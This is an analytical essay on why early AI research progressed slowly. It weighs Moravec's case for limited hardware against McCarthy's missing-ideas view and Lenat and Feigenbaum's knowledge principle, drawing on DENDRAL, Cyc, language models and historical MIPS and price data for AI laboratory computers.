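People who wrote reasoning programs had a mathematical argument against relying on speed, and the mathematician James Lighthill made it a central charge against AI in his 1973 report for a British research council. If a program has b choices at each step and looks d steps ahead, it must examine bᵈ sequences. A computer k times faster examines k times as many in the same time, which lets it look further ahead by

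extra steps = log k ÷ log b.

| Choices at each step | Extra steps on a machine 1,000 times faster | Extra steps on a machine 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 30 (roughly chess) | 2 | 4 |
| 250 (roughly the board game Go) | 1.25 | 2.5 |

The figure for chess comes from Marvin Minsky, co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who did the same arithmetic around 1990 in an interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH. Two moves ahead there are about a thousand possibilities, four moves ahead a million, and six moves ahead a billion. Exhaustive search works on small problems. Minsky recalled a puzzle that involved fitting five-square pieces into a rectangle. People spent hours on it, but a programmer at his laboratory found every solution in a couple of minutes by trying all the possibilities. For larger problems,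 he said, researchers had to prune the tree of possibilities.

Pruning a search can help as much as a far faster computer. A program with ten choices per step and time to examine a million sequences can look six steps ahead. Moravec's million-fold increase in speed would let it look twelve steps ahead. A rule that safely discards seven of the ten choices at each step would do the same on the original machine, because three choices over twelve steps make only 531,441 sequences.

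Minsky's example of such rules came from a program by his student James Slagle, which around 1960 solved symbolic integration problems from first-year calculus. It had about a hundred rules, including a dozen or so for detecting when an approach was getting too complicated and switching to another. According to Minsky, it earned an A on an MIT exam.

This is the strongest mathematical case for the missing-ideas view, but it depends on discarding moves safely. A program that discards the right move will fail at any search depth, so someone has to find a rule that keeps it. Researchers found good rules for calculus but had much less luck elsewhere. McCarthy thought the theory of computational complexity gave little guidance. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a question-and-answer article for laymen, he wrote that people often solve problems much faster than the general algorithms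 guarantee, and that neither complexity theorists nor AI researchers had been able to identify exactly which properties of problems and methods make this possible.

The arithmetic also does not apply to every kind of program. In perception, the work grows only in proportion to the number of pixels, operators and images. A machine a thousand times faster handles a thousand times as many images in the same time, and McCarthy's 160,000 seconds become 160. Similarly, a thousandfold gain in speed lets a researcher train a neural network with ten times the connections on a hundred times the examples. The resulting network may not be even twice as good, but the extra power does more than add three steps to a search.

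Learning has the further advantage that a program does most of its computation once, during training, whereas a search program must search again for each new problem. Moravec (1998) pointed this out for robots in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*. He proposed that computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as any that would fit in a robot, process large training sets and distil the results into efficient programs and settings to copy into every robot.

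So Moravec and McCarthy each had an argument that was sound for his own branch of AI. But many tasks that look like search problems may not have to be solved by search, which is a difficulty for McCarthy's argument. Go has the worst figures in the table, yet in 2016 AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players by combining search with neural networks trained on a huge number of positions. The networks supplied the pruning rule that nobody had managed to write by hand.

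### McCarthy and Minsky in later years

McCarthy never gave up the bold claim. In the 2007 revision of his article he wrote that computers "were fast enough if only we knew how to program them" thirty years earlier, which is almost exactly when he had read Moravec's draft. He thought most AI researchers agreed that fundamental new ideas were needed, and that nobody could therefore predict when human-level AI would arrive. Moravec recalled in 2004 that McCarthy, his adviser, used to joke that the field was short "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

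That joke reflects a disagreement about where ideas come from. In 2000 Moravec wrote that his own path, in which robots improve by small steps as animals did, "demands no great theories or insights", although they could help. In his exchange with Hanson he called it a giant mistake for McCarthy and the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon to think they could reach full intelligence by skimming off the conscious surface of human thought. On this view, a few geniuses would not have been enough, because most of what the brain does is unconscious and theorists could not notice it.

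McCarthy also argued that whenever a computer needs a great deal of computation to do as well as people, its designers do not understand the mechanisms the task requires. In his words, chess programs beat grandmasters by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". He complained that competition and commerce had taken over computer chess, as if geneticists after 1910 had organised fruit fly races and bred flies to win them. Go programs were still very bad in 2007, and he thought this showed which mechanism was missing. A human player divides the position into parts, analyses each, and works out how they interact, while chess programs consider the whole board at once.

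The principle is reasonable as a statement about science, since we learn little about how a person chooses a move from a program that examines millions of positions. It is a weak argument about what held AI back, because no result from faster hardware could count against it. If fast machines fail, McCarthy can say ideas are missing, and if they succeed, he can say ideas are still missing because the success took so much computation. Moravec's claim was about what machines would be able to do, and by that standard a chess program succeeds if it wins, even without understanding.

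The principle also assumes that an efficient method exists for people to find. Nobody has shown that a computer of 1977 could have matched a person, and McCarthy's argument from design is a reason to think it was possible, but not that it was likely.

On hardware, Minsky stood somewhere between McCarthy and Moravec, though he is often taken to be on McCarthy's side. He told WGBH that by 2000 or 2010 a desktop machine would perform ten billion operations a second, and that he "wouldn't be surprised" if this were enough to do everything a human brain does. That is about ten thousand times the speed of a PDP-10, so he was not saying that the old machines were sufficient. It is also a thousandth of the ten trillion operations a second that Moravec had estimated in the mid-1980s. Minsky allowed that it might take another ten or twenty years, and did not seem to think the date mattered much.

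Minsky thought the brain uses many ways of representing the world and switches between them when one gets stuck, and he was troubled that he could find almost nobody working on how to manage several at once. When Discover asked him whether AI had gone bust in the 1980s, he answered that it had run "out of high-level thinkers". He believed that with five good programmers he could build a machine of his own design in three to five years, and he did not mention needing a faster computer. In 2010, in NOVA's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, he said that true AI would not happen "without a good architecture". He also blamed two things other than a shortage of hardware or ideas: the decline of the great industrial laboratories and the lack of university posts for his students.

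Minsky's confidence is hard to assess because nobody built the machine. His estimate of three to five years deserves the same suspicion as Moravec's 1976 forecast that a million dollars would soon buy a million PDP-10s.

### Brooks weighs both explanations

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, took neither side. In *The relationship between matter and life* (2001), he asked why neither AI nor artificial life, the attempt to build systems that evolve and reproduce, had produced anything that could pass for a living thing for more than an instant. He agreed with Moravec that the computing power available to individual researchers had stood still until the early 1990s, though he dated the standstill only from about 1975.

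Brooks had good examples of what more computing power made possible. In the late 1970s, the vision researchers David Marr and Ellen Hildreth needed ten minutes of computer time to find the edges in a single image. By 2001, vision systems tracked several moving objects at 30 frames a second. In chess, Brooks thought the essential ideas were already present in MacHack, Richard Greenblatt's program of the mid-1960s. MacHack could process only a few thousand moves a second, while Deep Blue processed 200 million a second when it beat Kasparov in 1997.

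By the formula above, that increase allows only three or four more moves of exhaustive search, though pruning extends the search further. Yet Kasparov said afterwards that the machine played as though it had a plan. Brooks pointed out that it still had no strategic planning and was essentially the same as the versions Kasparov had played in the late 1980s. More speed had made the same method seem different in kind, and Brooks thought it might do the same for models of intelligence.

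Brooks listed four possible explanations for the remaining shortfall. Researchers might have a few parameters wrong, their models might be too simple, they might still lack computing power, or they might be missing something nobody had yet imagined. He thought the first two were unlikely because somebody should have stumbled on the right combination by then.

To explain the fourth, he imagined physicists who simulate falling objects but leave out mass. The objects fall correctly, and the error appears only when they collide. He also imagined a society that has never invented computers and finds a working one. He suspected that its scientists could measure the electrical signals for years but would not understand the machine until they had reinvented the notion of computation. A good mathematician of the late nineteenth century could have learned that notion in a few days. The missing principle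 of vision might be equally simple, and might let programs separate objects from their background, read facial expressions and recognise objects in general, none of which they could do well in 2001.

Brooks did not decide between the two explanations. His examples show that extra computing power had rescued some old methods, but his list of failures shows that a decade of rapidly improving hardware had not rescued them all. In hindsight, he was wrong to dismiss the possibility that researchers merely had a parameter wrong, such as using the usual three layers of units in neural networks when five might work better. General object recognition came in the 2010s from networks with more layers, trained on far more images and much faster hardware. This was closer to the explanations he had thought unlikely than to a new idea as fundamental as computation.

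### Can hardware date the arrival of AI?

A forecast based on hardware alone is incomplete if ideas and hardware can substitute for each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made this objection in 2021 in an invented dialogue with the Moravec of 1988, who had predicted that supercomputers would match the brain by about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that the date of human-level AI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of the first, nobody had a graph of the second, and the third was almost entirely unknown. The power required should fall as knowledge grows, so the available power must reach it at some point, but we can't work out when from the hardware graph alone.

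Yudkowsky supported this with an analogy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought comparing operations per second was no better, because brains and computers use their operations so differently. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain must work in short chains of steps across billions of cells. A processor can carry out billions of steps one after another, and some tasks take far less computation that way.

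The analogy seems too strong to me. A machine's wattage doesn't indicate what it computes, whereas Moravec compared the retina with robot programs that did roughly the same job and counted their instructions. That comparison is informative about edge detection. His extrapolation from the retina to the rest of the brain is weak because he had no programs to count there.

The forecast did fail in the way Yudkowsky described. Moravec reported in 2004 that several supercomputers could already perform more than ten trillion operations a second, his 1980s estimate for the whole brain, and none of them came near human intelligence. He could answer that nobody had made these machines available for robotics, and that he had since raised his estimate. Both answers are fair, but an estimate that changes by a factor of ten cannot be used to predict a date very precisely.

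Yudkowsky's objection is much less damaging to the claim about the past. His own account implies that people who know little about building minds need more computing power, so researchers with slow machines and few ideas would have been held back by both, and more of either would have helped. Nobody knows how much of one makes up for a lack of the other for intelligence as a whole, but chess programmers have measured this in chess by running modern programs on old computers.

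## The reply that programs lacked knowledge

Moravec thought AI lacked computing power, and McCarthy thought it lacked ideas. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Douglas Lenat, who had earned his doctorate there, thought it lacked knowledge about the world. Their "knowledge principle", set out in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987), was that a program performs a hard task well "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". By knowledge they meant facts, rules of thumb and good ways of representing a problem. They stressed "specific" because general methods of reasoning do not narrow a search far enough in any one subject.

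They also proposed that intelligent behaviour requires no sophisticated, undiscovered method of reasoning. They thought researchers already understood deduction, induction and analogy, and that a strategy for choosing among them was just more knowledge that people could write down. This contradicts McCarthy as much as Moravec.

The argument rests on a curve that relates a program's performance to how much knowledge it has. With too little, a program cannot even represent its problem. Beyond that point, each added piece of knowledge improves performance more than the one before, until the program performs like an ordinary practitioner. Further rules then mostly cover rare cases. Many useful tasks are narrow enough that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules bring a program to ordinary competence, and about as many again take it most of the way to expert level.

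### How DENDRAL narrowed its search

Their main evidence was DENDRAL, a program that Feigenbaum began at Stanford in 1965 with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and others. It worked out the structure of a molecule from its chemical formula and laboratory measurements. The atoms in C₂₀H₄₃N, for example, can be joined in millions of ways. Lenat and Feigenbaum listed how many candidate structures the program proposed as its builders added each kind of knowledge:

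| Knowledge added | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) data, which reflect each atom's surroundings | 1 |

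They argued that one way to speed up a blind search 43 million times was to wait until perhaps 1995 for a computer with 43 million processors. Another, already possible in 1965, was to talk to chemists who solved such problems routinely and write down what they used to avoid searching. Moravec's million-fold increase in computing power would not have been enough to match that speedup.

The table is less decisive than it looks. The drop from a million candidates to one came partly from new data, since rules for reading NMR data are useless without an NMR measurement of the molecule. And 43 million candidates are not many for a fast computer. If checking each one took a million instructions, a one-MIPS machine would need about 16 months, but a 500-MIPS machine of 1998 could finish in a day. Faster hardware could therefore have replaced the rules that prune the search, but the program would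 still have needed knowledge of chemistry to check each candidate against a spectrum.

The case for the knowledge principle is stronger for larger molecules, because the number of candidate structures grows exponentially with the size of the molecule. Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that knowledge may reduce the exponent, which a faster machine cannot do.

### Why writing the rules took so long

DENDRAL's successors became known as expert systems, programs that give specialist advice by applying if-then rules. Many were modeled on MYCIN, Edward Shortliffe's program for diagnosing bacterial infections. MYCIN's reasoning method was simple, and nearly all the work of building it went into getting the rules. The program started from a possible conclusion, looked for rules that would establish it, and then tried to establish the conditions of those rules in the same way.

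Builders could not get the rules just by asking experts, who had never put most of them into words. Instead, the builders wrote a first version of the program and ran it on cases. When it made a mistake, the expert looked at the chain of rules behind it and said what was wrong, and the builders added or changed a rule. MYCIN had a companion program, Teiresias, that guided the expert through this process. Most of the rules came from these corrections, and each correction needed a case on which the program failed and an expert with time to explain why.

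The builders also had to learn the subject. Mark Stefik and Peter Friedland spent two years learning molecular biology before they wrote their program Molgen. A faster computer would have shortened none of this work, only the wait while the program ran. The missing-knowledge view seems plainly right about what took the time in building expert systems.

Expert systems also failed abruptly outside their subject. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a program for skin diseases that examines a ten-year-old car with reddish spots and diagnoses measles. They thought that connecting many expert systems would not help, because each one simplified the world in its own way. If somebody drills a hole through the base of a milling machine, most people would see that it can still mill large parts but that small ones might fall through. A scheduling program whose rules treat the machine as a single unit cannot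 work this out. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that a program needs a broad stock of ordinary knowledge to fall back on.

Lenat had reached this conclusion through an experiment. His program Eurisko looked for new concepts and new rules of thumb, and it ran for several thousand hours of processor time in half a dozen subjects. He had expected processor time to be the limit, but he reported that the program ran out of things to discover because it lacked the common knowledge that any person has. His report is direct evidence against the hardware-first view, although it is one builder's judgement of his own program.

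### Forty years of Cyc

In 1984 Lenat started Cyc to supply that common knowledge by hand. His team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence and entered mainly what each writer had assumed the reader already knew. If an article says that a smelter uses coke to turn ore into metal, the reader infers that the coke and ore cost less than the metal. The team entered that inference and then the general rule that the products of commercial processes are worth more than their inputs.

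*CYC: A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure* (Lenat, 1995) gave more examples. You have to be awake to eat. Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. You can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. Because of exceptions such as heart surgery, the team filed each statement under the contexts in which it holds.

In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated how large such a collection would have to be, counting in frames, records that each describe one concept. Their three rough estimates were all near one million. One assumed 30 frames for each of 30,000 encyclopedia articles. Another, from Minsky, assumed a person stores four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood. They planned to write the collection by hand for about a decade. After that, they expected the program to learn faster by reading, and finally to make discoveries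 of its own.

*Douglas B. Lenat*, an obituary notice that circulated among researchers in 2023, and Yuxi Liu, in the essay *Cyc*, give later totals:

| | Forecast in 1987 | Lenat's report in 1995 | Later totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 200 person-years | 100 person-years | 2,000 person-years or more |
| Size | Under 1 million frames | 100,000 concepts, 1 million hand-written rules | 25 to 30 million rules |
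| Cost | $50 million | Not given | $200 million |
| Time | About 10 years | 11 years | About 40 years |

Frames and rules are different units, so the sizes are only roughly comparable, but the labour figures are a useful check on whether the work sped up. By 1995 the team had written about 10,000 rules per person-year, or one every 12 minutes of working time. The later totals work out at 12,500 to 15,000 rules per person-year, or one every eight to ten minutes. The pace therefore rose by about half at most, over a period in which computers became thousands of times faster. These totals also include programming and commercial work, but they should have risen much more if the program had begun to learn quickly by reading. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum correctly expected the speed of hand-coding to stay roughly constant, but the figures show no sign of the faster stage they expected to follow.

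Outsiders found it hard to judge what this work had produced. The Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt put a list of questions to Cyc in 1994. According to a later mailing-list message, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, the system contained the fact that bread is food but not that bread isn't a drink, or that food and drink normally exclude each other. The same message praised Cyc for finding inconsistencies and linking databases in areas its staff had covered. This is a second-hand account of one early demonstration, but such gaps are to be expected when people have to think of every fact.

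In *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* (1997), the philosopher Jack Copeland criticised Cyc's foundations. Lenat's team had spent most of its first five years choosing the basic categories into which Cyc sorts the world, but Copeland thought this work had "hardly scratched the surface". For example, he thought the team had been hasty in defining a substance as the set of all its instances.

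Cyc's makers continued to declare progress, and in 2016 they told the press that it was ready for use (MIT Technology Review, *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, 2016). In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), the software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram called Cyc a magnificent experiment but said he had never managed to use it. Liu found no evidence of general intelligence and said the company's secrecy made the question harder to settle. Cyc did find customers, and Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among the organisations that asked for its help with tasks such as detecting insider trading and streamlining databases.

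### Hanson and Duch against Moravec

Hanson objected in 1998 that Moravec's successes came from fields that researchers had avoided as limited by computing. Lenat and Feigenbaum had already drawn this division in their 1987 paper, where they allowed that a large enough increase in speed could solve some special tasks without the knowledge principle. They named beating everyone at chess and understanding spoken words in real time, and both were on Moravec's list of successes 11 years later. Because Lenat and Feigenbaum had made exceptions for these tasks in advance, those successes do not count against the missing-knowledge view.

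Hanson added that researchers in the other fields already attributed slow progress to the huge amount of knowledge that somebody would have to encode. If they were right, faster computers gave no particular reason to expect better programs. Cyc fits his argument well, because its team got much faster machines after 1990 but kept writing rules at about the same speed.

Moravec replied that intuition "requires Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether the acquisition of that knowledge would keep pace with hardware. Moravec did not answer this directly, but he wrote that larger AI systems would require far more experiment and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted. He hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for this work.

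This is a large concession, because if data gathering depends on an industry that does not yet exist, hardware alone does not set the date. But Moravec's estimate of terabytes was also a problem for Lenat. If each of Cyc's 25 million rules took a hundred characters, together they would take up 2.5 gigabytes, or 1/400 of a terabyte. The comparison is crude, because a rule conveys more than an ordinary sentence of the same length. Still, if Moravec's figure was anywhere near right, no team could have typed in enough knowledge.

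Duch's objection was broader. He was surprised that Moravec emphasized speed so much, since Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised its machines by their logical inferences per second and had achieved little. He asked whether speed and memory would solve the classical problems of AI, such as representing complicated knowledge, space and time, or building a store of common sense like Cyc's. "Speed is just one necessary condition", he wrote. He thought the other condition, the proper structure, was fairly simple for chess, more complicated for Go and much more complicated for everyday thinking.

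Moravec could have accepted most of this. Like Yudkowsky's objection, it weakens his forecasts more than his account of the years before 1990.

### What language models changed

Large language models are neural networks that learn by predicting the next word of a text. They are the most relevant development to this argument since 1998, because they acquired the broad everyday knowledge that Lenat wanted without anyone entering it as rules.

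Lenat had given reasons to think this was impossible. In 1995 he compared the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" with the same sentence using "advocated" in place of "feared". A reader sees at once that "they" means the police in the first and the demonstrators in the second. Lenat wrote that statistics about which words occur together do not resolve such questions, while a few facts about police and demonstrators make them trivial. He thought a program had to understand language to learn from reading, but needed common sense to understand language. Hand-coding a million rules was meant to break this circle.

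Language models now resolve sentences of this kind, including new ones that can't have been in their training data. A network needs no understanding to start learning to predict the next word. Its connections are random at first and it predicts badly, but every word of text provides a correction, and as it improves it can learn from subtler patterns.

Lenat's other reason was that books leave out common sense, because nobody bothers to print that you have to be awake to eat. But stories still reflect this fact, since their characters rarely eat while asleep. A network that has learned this pattern will predict stories slightly better. Each passage gives only weak evidence of such facts, which is probably why the method needs so much text.

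The amount of computation follows from the rule of thumb given earlier for training compute. For a network with 100 billion connections that passes once through a trillion words,

6 × 10¹¹ connections × 10¹² words = 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

Even if each FLOP took only one instruction, a one-MIPS computer would need about 19 billion years, longer than the age of the universe. A trillion words of English take up about six terabytes, so Moravec's guess about the amount of knowledge was reasonable, but he wrongly expected robots to gather it.

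So Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that competence in language depends on vast knowledge of the world. They had always expected machines to learn by reading one day, but they wrongly thought people would have to enter the first million items beforehand. In their 1987 paper they mocked the wish for an easier way with the line "If only our neural net were big enough". A big enough network turned out to be most of what was needed, together with a huge supply of digital text that did not exist in 1987. McCarthy's side can fairly add that somebody also had to find a network design that learns well from text. But even with the design and the text, no laboratory of the 1980s could have tried the method at this scale.

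Some researchers think the older programme's work is unfinished. The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in *Doug Lenat 1950–2023* that getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done", though he did not propose Cyc as a replacement for language models. Lenat himself argued near the end of his life that joining a commonsense engine like Cyc to a language model could make the model more trustworthy and predictable, according to Stanford Magazine. The first ChatGPT's mistakes gave his argument some support. When somebody asked it Pratt's 1994 questions, it answered that San Francisco is not west of New York, according to *AI humor of the day*, a thread on a programmers' forum. Later models make such simple errors much less often, so these errors are weak evidence that a hand-built stock of common sense is still needed.

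In the systems of 2025 and 2026, hand-built knowledge mostly serves as a reference or a check. A company's AI assistant looks up prices, policies or customer records in databases that people maintain, because a model's memory of its training text is unreliable on such details and goes out of date. Programs that prove theorems often write their proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker rejects any step that does not follow from earlier ones. They draw on mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that mathematicians wrote largely by hand. Like Cyc, mathlib is a large body of formal statements that many people entered over years, but it covers a subject whose experts had already put their knowledge into words.

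## Did AI research computers stay near one MIPS?

Moravec's claim that AI's machines stayed near one MIPS can be tested with old price lists and speed ratings, because it concerns which computers laboratories used. The appendix to his 1998 article gives the year, price, memory and speed of about 150 computers, including most of those he named as AI's machines. John McCallum's *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003* separately lists several hundred computers. It gives their speeds as multiples of that of Digital's VAX-11/780, which the industry treated as a one-MIPS machine.

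### The machines one by one

| Machine | Year | Speed in Moravec's text (MIPS) | Speed in his appendix (MIPS) | Speed in McCallum's list (VAX-11/780 = 1) | Price in Moravec's appendix | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 704 | 1955 | "A good fraction" of 1 | 0.05 | 0.006 | $2 million | One job at a time |
| PDP-1 | 1960 | "A good fraction" of 1 | 0.12 | 0.003 | $150,000 | Usually one |
| PDP-6 | 1964 | "A good fraction" of 1 | 0.17 | – | $300,000 | Shared |
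| PDP-10, KA-10 model | 1968 | Just under 1 | 0.66 | 0.20 | $500,000 | Shared |
| PDP-10, KL-10 model | 1975 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | $500,000 | Shared |
| VAX-11/780 | 1977 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $200,000 | Shared |
| Lisp machines | Early 1980s | – | – | – | – | One |
| Sun-3 | 1986 | About 1 | 2.1 | – | $10,000 | One |

Moravec's appendix supports his claim less well than his text does. The 704 ran at about a nineteenth of a MIPS, which few people would call a good fraction, and the PDP-1 at an eighth. The Sun-3 was about 17 times faster than the PDP-1. The fairest starting point for his claim is the IBM 7090 of 1959, a $3 million machine that ran some early AI programs. It ran at a third of a MIPS, so the Sun-3 was only about six times faster 27 years later.

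Moravec's and McCallum's lists disagree most about the earliest machines. McCallum took those ratings from an index that Kenneth Knight published in the 1960s, which also depended on memory and word length, so a small machine like the PDP-1 scored low. But McCallum also recorded addition times of 10 microseconds for the PDP-1 and 24 for the 704, and the resulting rates of 100,000 and 42,000 additions a second are close to Moravec's figures. If Knight's index is the better measure of useful work, the case for a freeze in computing power is even weaker, since the KL-10 would then have been almost 500 times as powerful as the PDP-1.

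Prices are also uncertain. Moravec wrote that the AI centres of the 1960s bought machines for "a few million dollars", and named the PDP-1 and PDP-6, but his appendix prices them at $150,000 and $300,000. Disks, terminals and extra memory could account for some of the gap. McCallum lists the PDP-1 at $542,000 and the KL-10 at $900,000. He lists the VAX at $500,000 in 1979, $184,000 in 1983 and $145,000 in 1985, so laboratories that waited until 1985 paid less than a third as much for the same speed.

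Moravec's appendix leaves out the Lisp machines, although they were the computers most closely associated with AI in the early 1980s. Engineers at MIT's AI laboratory designed the first ones in the 1970s, and companies such as Symbolics sold them for about $100,000 each. Each served one user and had special hardware for running Lisp. A MIPS rating would be a poor measure of their speed, because one of their instructions could do the work of several on an ordinary computer.

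### Faster machines until 1975, cheaper ones afterwards

Moravec explained the freeze by saying that budgets per machine fell as fast as computing got cheaper. His appendix makes it possible to check this, because it gives prices in 1997 dollars:

| Period | Machines compared | Speed of each machine | Price of each machine | Speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964–1975 | PDP-6 and KL-10 | 14 times higher | 9 percent lower | 15 times higher |
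| 1975–1986 | KL-10 and Sun-3 | 11 percent lower | 91 times lower | 81 times higher |

His mechanism fits the second period almost perfectly, when the whole gain went into cheaper machines. In the first period, nearly the whole gain went into speed, so the PDP models that an AI laboratory could buy got faster during the 1960s and early 1970s. Brooks accepted that there had been a standstill but dated it only from about 1975, and these figures support that date.

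Laboratories did not always have the latest model, however. Moravec's 1976 essay used the KA-10 as the typical computer of a major AI centre, although it was eight years old and the KL-10 had been on sale for a year. Stanford got its KL-10 only in the late 1970s. For most of that decade, then, researchers' computers stayed at one speed mainly because nobody replaced them. This was also due to a shortage of money, but it left laboratories with old machines rather than small ones.

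The freeze also ended a little earlier than the date Moravec gives. All ten computers that his appendix lists for 1990 ran at 10 MIPS or more, and a Dell personal computer that ran at 12.5 MIPS cost $2,900. Even in 1988, a PC with a 386 processor ran at 4.3 MIPS and cost $2,450. A researcher still working at one MIPS in 1990 must have had a machine that was several years old or very cheap.

In 1997 a Gateway PC cost $2,950 and ran at 350 MIPS, 28 times as fast as the 1990 Dell, so the speed of a new $3,000 computer doubled about every 17 or 18 months. By Moravec's account, the power of AI's machines doubled every year during the thaw. One would expect this faster rate if researchers were also replacing machines that had fallen behind.

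Moravec's contrast between AI and the rest of computing also needs correcting. He compared AI's one MIPS with a hundred-thousand-fold growth in "general computer power", but his appendix shows growth on that scale only in speed per dollar. The 1990 Dell gave about 150,000 times as much speed per dollar as the IBM 7090. The speed of the fastest computers grew much less. The Cray-2 supercomputer of 1985 was rated at 824 MIPS, about 2,500 times the speed of the 7090, so AI's machines fell behind the fastest ones by a factor of hundreds.

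### What a MIPS rating hides

Digital marketed the VAX-11/780, the machine that defined the MIPS unit, as a one-MIPS computer because it performed about as well as an IBM mainframe, the System/370 model 158, that the industry accepted as running at one MIPS. The VAX's rating was not a count of its instructions. According to Antonio, a contributor to a mailing list for collectors of old computers and a weak source, it executed only half a million of its own instructions a second. One VAX instruction could do the work of two on another machine, which explains the difference. Most later ratings compared a machine with the VAX on some set of test programs.

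A computer's MIPS rating could change by a third depending on the test. The processor company MIPS, which shares its name with the unit, found in 1987 that its M/1000 ran two small tests 13 to 14 times faster than a VAX-11/780. It rated the machine at only 10 because it thought large, ordinary programs were a better guide. Ratings of older machines vary more. In the two lists, the KL-10's speed ranges from about 1 to 2.3 times that of the VAX, and for an IBM 370/168 Moravec gives 8.9 MIPS and McCallum 1.4. A twofold difference between AI's machines is therefore hard to interpret, although a tenfold difference is probably real.

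*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* gives McCarthy's processing times for one picture, which make the KL-10 five times faster than the KA-10. This estimate is well supported. Moravec's appendix implies a factor of 3.5 and McCallum's main ratings imply 7, but McCallum also lists speeds from an older survey. Those are 166 thousand operations per second for the KA-10 and 829 thousand for the KL-10, a factor of almost exactly five.

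MIPS ratings are a poor guide to floating-point speed, which matters most for neural networks. McCallum lists results on LINPACK, a standard program that solves systems of linear equations. The VAX-11/780, nominally a one-MIPS machine, ran at 0.14 million FLOP per second, or about one FLOP for every seven nominal instructions. The Cray-1 ran at 12 million. If a one-MIPS machine could train a small network in a week at one FLOP per instruction, the same training would have taken seven weeks at the VAX's measured speed and about 14 hours on the Cray. MIPS Computer Systems warned in its 1988 performance report that floating-point speed varied more between machines than integer speed and improved more slowly relative to the VAX. The freeze was therefore more severe for researchers who trained networks than the MIPS figures suggest.

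The memory of AI research computers grew much faster than their speed, rising more than 200-fold from the PDP-1 to the Sun-3. According to Moravec's appendix, the PDP-1 had about 18 kilobytes, the PDP-6 had 70, the KA-10 had 560, and the KL-10, VAX and Sun-3 each had between 4 and 8 megabytes. The ratio of memory to speed ranged from about 0.14 megabytes per MIPS for the PDP-1 to 8 for the VAX, whereas Moravec thought computers naturally have about one.

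A single picture had filled the memory of the machine Moravec used in the 1970s. A Sun-3 ran no faster than a KL-10, but it could hold dozens of small pictures at once, or a large collection of rules. Programs that had been impossible in 1968 for lack of memory became possible in 1986 through larger memory alone.

Until workstations arrived, most AI researchers shared a computer that switched rapidly between their programs. In 1976 Moravec estimated that sharing cut the power available to each user about tenfold. He put a typical AI centre's machine at no more than 10 million bits per second on his information-theoretic measure, which left each user about a million. Using a reasonably efficient high-level language cut this by another factor of ten, and running a program through an interpreter could reduce it to 10,000. A researcher running interpreted Lisp on a shared machine might therefore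 have had a thousandth of the power on which Moravec based his comparison with the brain.

A personal machine removed the first of these losses. A user with a tenth of a KA-10 had about 0.07 MIPS, and a Sun-3 gave its user about 30 times as much. Lisp machines also reduced the other losses by running Lisp faster. A chart that records one speed for each machine shows none of these gains.

Time-sharing also affects McCarthy's argument that Moravec could have processed one picture in two days, because Moravec had left it out of his estimate. With a tenth of the machine, 160,000 seconds of computing takes 18 days on the older PDP-10 and almost four days on the KL-10, which makes the demonstration more tedious but still quite possible. The tenfold loss is an average for busy periods, and a researcher willing to work at night could often have most of the machine.

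If computing power is measured per user instead of per machine, the stagnation falls in a different decade. A PDP-1 user with the machine to himself had about 0.12 MIPS, and a user with a tenth of a KL-10 had 0.23, so power per person only about doubled between 1960 and 1975. It then rose ninefold by the time of the Sun-3, while the speed of the machines had stopped growing. Moravec's phrase "available to individual AI programs" could refer to either measure. An overnight calculation depends on the speed of the whole machine, while a programmer who edits and tests all day depends on his share of it.

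### Laboratories that had something faster

Hanson asked Moravec for evidence about the fastest machine available to any AI researcher. Several groups had more than one MIPS, though usually less computing power than one would expect from the machine's name.

Carnegie Mellon built two large multiprocessors in the 1970s. C.mmp joined 16 PDP-11 minicomputers, and Cm* joined about 50 of the smaller LSI-11s. By McCallum's ratings, the 16 minicomputers together had 1.1 times the speed of a VAX, assuming all were PDP-11/40s, and the 50 smaller ones had 0.9 times. Those ratings may be too low. If each of the 16 had been as fast as the PDP-11/70, the top of the range, which Moravec's appendix rates at 0.4 MIPS, the total would have been 6.4 MIPS. C.mmp therefore ran at between about one and six MIPS, and only when users could divide a program evenly among its processors. Researchers learned from these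 machines how to program many processors at once, but the machines did not put Carnegie Mellon far ahead in speed.

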